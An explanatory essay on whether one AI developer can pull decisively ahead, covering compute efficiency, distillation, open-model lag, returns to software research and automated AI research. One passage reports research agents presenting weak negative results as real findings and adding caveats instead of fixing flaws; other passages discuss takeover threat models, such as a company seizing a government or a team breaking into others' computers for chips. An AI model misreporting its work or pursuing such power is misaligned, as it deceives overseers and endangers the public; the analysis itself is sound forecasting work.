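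Efficiency also varied among models from the same developer. After adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some of this variation comes from specialisation and some from experiments that went badly. Some could also come from new secrets, because the formula gives each company one average advantage for the whole period. If a company made a discovery in 2024, much of the benefit would appear as an unexplained improvement in its later models.

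### How far to trust the 80 to 90 per cent

The figure for the frontier depends heavily on estimates of compute. Mertens and colleagues estimate that GPT-4.5 used about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, while another estimate, 18 times GPT-4's compute, is about a tenth of that. With the lower estimate and the same slope, compute would contribute 2.1 instead of 2.9 to the change in log-odds, which is still most of the improvement.

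As a check, they repeated the analysis without these uncertain estimates, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model. They put its training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but Epoch AI's estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 19 times less. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, and they probably counted all its parameters, including those it doesn't use for a given token. With Epoch AI's figure and the same slope, compute would explain only about a quarter of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to DeepSeek-V3. The study therefore supports the view that compute plays a large role, but doesn't establish its precise share.

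It also provides little evidence about the secrets of the leading closed developers. The central estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times as efficient as a small developer, but the standard error allows anything from about a fifth as efficient to 550 times as efficient. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise.

The study leaves out reasoning models because the compute they use while answering is unknown. When the ten with available data were included, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale, though compute remained the largest factor. The results also vary with the test. On a set of hard mathematics problems, shared progress was worth 11 times more compute, and the gap between a developer's efficient and inefficient models rose to 186 times. The data extend no later than March 2025.

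If every developer uses a method that makes compute more productive, the formula attributes the resulting gains to compute, so even an accurate share for compute would not show that insights were unimportant. The small term for a developer's own methods is more relevant here, because it suggests that the best models of this period did not get their lead from one company's secret methods.

### How insights spread

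Google published the transformer, which let its rivals use it. AI companies now publish less about their best models, but insights still reach rivals when researchers talk to friends at other companies or change jobs. In a crowded field, several teams may also find the same idea independently, as three inventors did with continuous cracking in 1909.

Sometimes a rival only needs to know that something is possible in order to reproduce it. Ho compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after Roger Bannister did. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public. Reasoning models spread in much the same way after o1.

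Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, lets a rival gain an ability without learning the insight behind it. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 into a smaller model. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models, and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude.

But distillation works less well as the copy gets smaller. On the AIME, where R1 scored 79.8 per cent, a distilled model with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5 and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. Ho also expects that the copies often do better on popular tests than in general use, and that developers who want strong reasoning will still need to do their own reinforcement learning. He guesses that distillation could make a tenfold disadvantage in compute several times smaller without removing it.

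Leading companies can slow this down by releasing their best models only to selected customers, so that rivals can't distil them, and by paying to keep their staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Copying also takes time and compute. A rival that knew exactly how a new model worked would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and it usually has to find out which details matter first. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese companies that have done a lot of catching up, still spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs. Large companies also learn from small labs. When a small lab publishes a good idea, the largest companies read the paper and can often hire its authors.

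### How far open models lag

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, give a rough idea of how quickly abilities spread. Epoch AI takes the best open model on each day and looks for the most recent date when the best model overall was not clearly better than it. The British government's AI Security Institute compares open and closed models on hacking tasks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for hacking and assembling IKEA furniture. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures how long open models took to match the closed model that began each new stage of AI.

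| Ability | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Work as an agent, starting from Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |

The first figure rises to six months if the open model has to score higher than the closed one, not just be statistically hard to tell apart from it. It is also unclear whether the lag is shrinking. On hacking, it has shrunk from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured for most of 2025, but on general capability it has grown slightly from Epoch AI's earlier estimate of three months.

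Cloutier and colleagues think the time to catch up halves with each stage, from 8.5 months for reasoning models to 4.8 for agents. But they chose the tests partly by taste, and there have been only three stages. If they had started the latest stage with GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5, which scored lower on their tests, the lag would have been six months. They measure the 8.5 months for reasoning models from o1-preview to the May 2025 update of R1, but on Epoch AI's index the original R1 had already passed o1-preview in January.

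### Why a lag in capability is not a lag in ideas

A developer can know everything its rivals know and still trail them because it has fewer chips. Suppose that each year training compute grows fourfold and software becomes ten times more efficient, which is Ho's best guess. Effective compute then grows 40-fold a year. A developer with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would be log 10 ÷ log 40 ≈ 0.62 years behind, or about seven and a half months. That is longer than most of the lags in the table, so a shortage of compute could explain them even if the trailing developers learned new ideas without delay.

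Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, is a real case of this kind. It scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, slightly below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored almost six months earlier. But Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh as much training compute as GPT-5, though its figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi's developer, Moonshot, was therefore probably using compute more efficiently than OpenAI had for GPT-5. Some of that efficiency may have come from distillation, so the comparison doesn't prove that Moonshot had learned all of OpenAI's methods.

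The lag in ideas can also be longer than the lag in capability. The lag is usually measured from a model's release, but GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. A company that uses a model internally for seven months, then stays ahead of open models for another four, has had the benefit for almost a year. Epoch AI thinks its four-month estimate may be too low, because leading developers don't release everything they have and open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

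Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) show in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that whether the gap shrinks or persists can also depend on how people measure it. They compare developers whose spending keeps growing with developers on a fixed budget, who gain only from better hardware and shared methods. The two groups eventually converge on any measure with a maximum, such as a test score, but they don't on many measures without one.

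Suppose the leader always makes a tenth as many mistakes as the follower. When the follower gets 90 per cent of steps right, the leader gets 99, so they are nine points apart. Later, when the follower gets 99 per cent right and the leader 99.9, the gap is less than one point. But on a 1,000-step task that fails if any step is wrong, the leader now succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and the follower almost never does. Two systems four months apart on a test could therefore differ greatly in what they can be trusted to do alone.

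### Insights that make training cheap

All this assumes that a team needs a lot of compute to benefit from its insight. Byrnes expects a brain-like method that needs only a handful of chips, and a team with little compute could keep the gain from an insight like that. If a new method were 1,000 times more efficient, the lab with a twentieth of its rival's compute would have 50 times its rival's effective compute. And if the method soon stopped improving with scale, the rival would gain little from its extra chips even after copying it.

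In an essay for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that such innovations are possible in principle but says they are probably hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. Byrnes answers the same objection with his comparison to the Riemann hypothesis.

But if training took much less compute, a leader would also lose much of what now protects it. A rival that learned the method would no longer need three months and a huge cluster to use it. If one training run took ten chips and two weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could do 10,000 runs at once and work out missing details by trial and error, even if it had heard only a rough description of the method. Smaller groups could follow soon afterwards. Ho gives the example of a novice who wants to build a biological weapon and, as efficiency improves, eventually has enough compute to train a model that can help.

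Chips would still matter after training, because they limit how many copies of an AI a developer can run. A rival with twenty times as many chips could run twenty times as many copies of an equally good system. To keep its lead, the first team would have to turn its insight into something harder to copy, such as money, chips or control over other people's computers, before the method spread. AISI treats the lag of open models as time for defenders to prepare, and the first team would have about as long. To make up a twentyfold shortage of chips in four months, it would have to double its supply every four weeks.

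A team that released nothing might have longer than four months before rivals caught up. The teams that copied o1 and AlphaFold 2 knew those systems existed, whereas this team's rivals would have no outputs to distil and no sign that the method worked. But acquiring that many chips would be hard to hide, whether the team bought them or broke into them, and rivals who noticed would have a reason to investigate.

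## Small improvements made by one developer's automated researchers

A developer with plenty of chips might not need a large insight to pull ahead. If a hundred companies each find one improvement that makes AI systems 1 per cent better, none of them gets far ahead. But if AI agents at one company find all hundred improvements, the gains compound and its systems become 2.7 times better.

Hanson expects developers to stay close together because many firms contribute small advances and each relies on the others' work. Automated research could change that. A company that can run thousands of copies of its best AI researcher no longer needs the rest of the field for most of its ideas, and it can keep the copies' findings to itself. Takeoff could then be local even though progress would still come from many small improvements.

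### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that even a gradual, or "soft", takeoff could give one project a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). He used "soft takeoff" to mean something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He restated and corrected the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

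He thinks that a 30-year lead in technology was enough to conquer the world during and after the Industrial Revolution, but probably not for much of history before it. He infers that faster progress shortens the lead a conqueror needs. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be enough. Leads of that length are fairly common today, and he thinks a company could keep one for a few years because it would have to protect only its own ideas during that time, whereas spies in the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal from a whole economy.

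Kokotajlo later realised that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 1,000 secret ideas and its rivals would need a year to find as many. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals would need only about five weeks. The company would then need 10,000 secret ideas to be a year ahead.

Whether the lead in time shrinks depends on where the leader's progress comes from. If every company relies entirely on its own research, the second company goes through the same stages as the first and stays the same amount of time behind. Kokotajlo compares them to two identical cars speeding up along the same slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that started three seconds ahead stays three seconds ahead. If the leader instead finds only 10 per cent of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90 per cent from public research, most of the acceleration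 helps its rivals just as much, and its lead in time shrinks dramatically.

Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive lead is possible. He guesses that doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff would probably be enough for one corporation, but he doesn't derive this figure from his model. He imagines the corporation gaining control of a government through lobbying and activism, not war. Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but did not think a company could.

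One reader suggested that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as research does, because they depend on people. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader, but was unsure whether it would make up for the shrinking lead.

### What a four-month lead is worth

Ho's best guess is that software becomes ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, a four-month lead is worth 10^(4/12), or about 2.2 times as much compute. Now suppose automated researchers make progress ten times faster, so that software becomes ten times more efficient about every five weeks. The value of the lead then depends on how much faster rivals can copy:

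| How quickly rivals copy | Length of the lead | Value of the lead in compute |
|---|---|---|
| As quickly as now | 4 months | About 2,150 times |
| Three times as quickly | 40 days | 13 times |
| Ten times as quickly | 12 days | 2.2 times |

A company could build the largest of these leads from fewer than 800 successive improvements of 1 per cent each. Greenblatt roughly estimates that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 1.2 standard deviations of ability. By that estimate, a 2,150-fold lead adds about four standard deviations, and a 2.2-fold lead adds less than half of one.

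The result also depends on why copying is slow. If rivals need four months because they don't know the leader's methods, faster research inside the leading company could make its lead enormous. But if they need four months mainly to train a new model, the leader faces the same delay. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show that once research is fast enough, the time needed to turn an improvement into a better AI researcher limits how quickly gains can compound. A company that takes three months to train each model can't use this month's discoveries to speed up next month's research, except those that work without retraining.

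### Returns to software research

With a fixed supply of chips, automated research would keep accelerating only if its results sped up further research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slowed it down. Forecasters describe this balance with a number, r, called the returns to software research. Each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ, so efficiency doubles when r is 1 and quadruples when r is 2.

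Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets a company do twice as much research on the same chips. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months, the next three take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months |
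| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3 months | 2.1 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Efficiency still improves when r is below 1, but more and more slowly. This threshold is close to the one Yudkowsky described in 2008, except that researchers can try to estimate r from past progress. According to Epoch AI, published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

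An r above 1 also makes a head start more valuable. Suppose r is 2 and two companies with equal chips automate their research four months apart, without learning from each other. When the second company starts, the first company's software is about 1.5 times as efficient. Fourteen months later, it is nearly seven times as efficient as the second's, even though both companies could have had the same ideas.

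### What could hold the loop back

The most serious obstacle may be that many past gains depended on scale. New software can spread through a data centre in days, but building more chips takes much longer, so training compute would grow slowly during a software explosion. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the efficiency gained since 2012 came from methods that became more valuable as compute grew. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute stayed constant. That would halve r, for example from 1.5 to 0.75, which Forethought accepts could "very plausibly block" an explosion.

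One reply is that researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because they knew larger runs were coming. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that AI researchers with a fixed supply of compute might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories do today. Ho adds that better training data may depend less on scale than better algorithms do. He still thinks lack of compute would probably be a strong constraint, but gives roughly a 15 per cent chance that automated research would make software around 100,000 times more efficient in a year.

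Experiments need compute too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs and the rest into experiments and other training. A company that replaced 1,000 human researchers with a million AIs would still have to share the same chips among them. The AIs could choose and design their experiments more carefully, but nobody knows how far better judgement can replace experiments. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of those colleagues, had earlier tried to estimate this from changes in the relative cost of researchers and compute, but their result was inconclusive.

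A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the loop, but it could also concentrate progress at the developer with the most chips. If every developer had as many AI researchers as it could use, that developer could test the most ideas.

Forethought considers data a weaker obstacle. More efficient software gets the same ability from less compute and data, and researchers can use the same data in many experiments, so the loop doesn't need an ever-growing supply. But Forethought expects two other problems with data to slow the loop down. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts and human-written software. Once AIs surpass the experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves. AIs also learn today's methods from millions of human-written posts and programs, and no such collection will exist for a method an AI has just invented.

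Forethought argues that these data problems would slow every step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and each took 50 per cent longer, they would take 18, 12 and 8 months, so progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long. This argument assumes that the delay stays proportional. If good data became harder to produce the further AIs got beyond human experts, later steps might take longer than earlier ones. Forethought also thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research itself.

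### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep getting faster without any growth in human labour or training compute. They point out that fully automated research would not guarantee this, because new ideas might become harder to find faster than AIs became better at finding them. Their condition is

r × (effect of capability on research) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

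They put r at about 1, because software efficiency and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where a tenfold gain in software efficiency adds about 15 points. With these figures, each additional point takes about 15 per cent more research than the one before. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each point also makes research at least 15 per cent more productive.

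To estimate the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that Claude made them four times as productive. That is a gain of about 9 per cent per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the true gain is very likely smaller than fourfold, but that each point has been adding more to research productivity as models improve.

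The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of software progress. If software becomes ten times more efficient each year, as Ho guesses, and the other figures stay the same, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, so the reported 9 per cent would be enough. But if engineers are only twice as productive, which is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a METR survey, the effect is about 4 per cent per point, which is below the threshold on either estimate of software progress. Halving r from 2.1 to allow for scale-dependent gains would also raise the threshold back to about 15 per cent.

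### What automated researchers can do so far

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. The company calls this an example of Amdahl's law, the principle that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take most of the time. If writing code took half an engineer's time and now takes none, the engineer can finish at most twice as much work.

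Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also describes CORE-Bench, which gives a model the code and data behind a published paper and asks it to reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is useful practice for research, but someone else has already chosen the question and found a method that works.

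Cunningham and colleagues report two more of Anthropic's own measurements. Lines of code added to the company's software per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, although progress need not have risen as much. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This comparison is more relevant to finding insights than the amount of code, but a research project requires many decisions in a row, and an early mistake can waste all the later work.

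OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. The figure shows that OpenAI finds its agents worth running, but not how much they contribute, and the share may have been tiny to begin with. OpenAI also said that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the post-training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that this is missing from the model's 81-page system card, OpenAI's report on its safety and capabilities.

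Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do a whole research project. They took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use, additional money for chips, and internet access. The original authors then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing it for the conference. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

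The agents started with ideas much like the original authors', but tested them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, then presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. None of the dozens of reviews recommended acceptance, and many raised problems that the human authors later raised too. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

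A second test on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, produced nearly all the same failures. Still, two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

Other AI-written papers have passed blind review. One of three that the company Sakana submitted to a 2025 workshop scored above the acceptance threshold. But a developer can submit many papers and publicise only the successes. Acceptance also depends heavily on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the results implied that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

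### If small improvements come first

These results suggest that AI will automate small improvements before deep insights. An agent trying to make a program faster can run it and see immediately whether a change helped. The value of a new architecture may become clear only in a large training run. Deciding that a line of research is hopeless also takes judgement that the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests lacked.

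Even small improvements may run out. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up nanoGPT training, as human contributors do in the public speedrun. The human contributors' time costs roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speedup. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress almost stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The finding comes from a single run, and the company Prime Intellect has reported that its agents beat a human baseline on the same kind of task.

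Cunningham and colleagues expect automation of this kind to produce "growth spurts". If half the cost of training comes from a process that AI can improve and half from one it can't, then even making the first process free only halves the total cost. Some processes also have a natural limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

A burst of small improvements gives a developer a lasting lead only if rivals can't make the same improvements. Improvements that are easy to check are also easy for a rival's agents to find, especially if the rival can buy access to an equally good model. The leader could keep its best agents for internal use, and could run more of them if it had more chips. But if both companies end up finding the same easy improvements, the leader's advantage lasts only until its rival catches up.

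Secrecy can also slow the company that practices it. In Burtsev's model, progress sustains itself if each improvement leads to more than one other of the same size. Suppose an improvement at either of two companies leads to 0.7 more at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Progress at each company would die out on its own, but together they get 1.1 new improvements for every old one, so progress accelerates. If one company stops sharing but keeps learning from the other, progress no longer sustains itself at either. The secretive company may move ahead of its rival, but both eventually progress more slowly. Burtsev's model is theoretical, and nobody has measured these numbers for real developers.

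Thousands of small improvements would therefore produce a lasting lead only if a company's agents kept finding them long after the easy ones were gone, faster than rivals' agents could and with little outside help. The resulting collection could be harder to copy than one large insight. A departing employee can explain the main idea of the transformer in an afternoon but can't remember a thousand adjustments to a training program. However, someone who stole the code would get them all at once.

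### If deep insights come first

An AI that was unusually good at finding deep insights would make the older picture, in which a single discovery creates the lead, largely right again. Forethought expects automated researchers to invent techniques as important as the transformer, and eventually a learning algorithm that needs as little data as a person does. Patel thinks today's models lack the ability to find such insights.

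One kind of research could also soon follow the other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built only to improve its score on narrow tests might find a much better way to learn, which would then help with everything else. In that case, a developer might build a modest lead from many small improvements, and that lead could determine which developer finds the large insight first.
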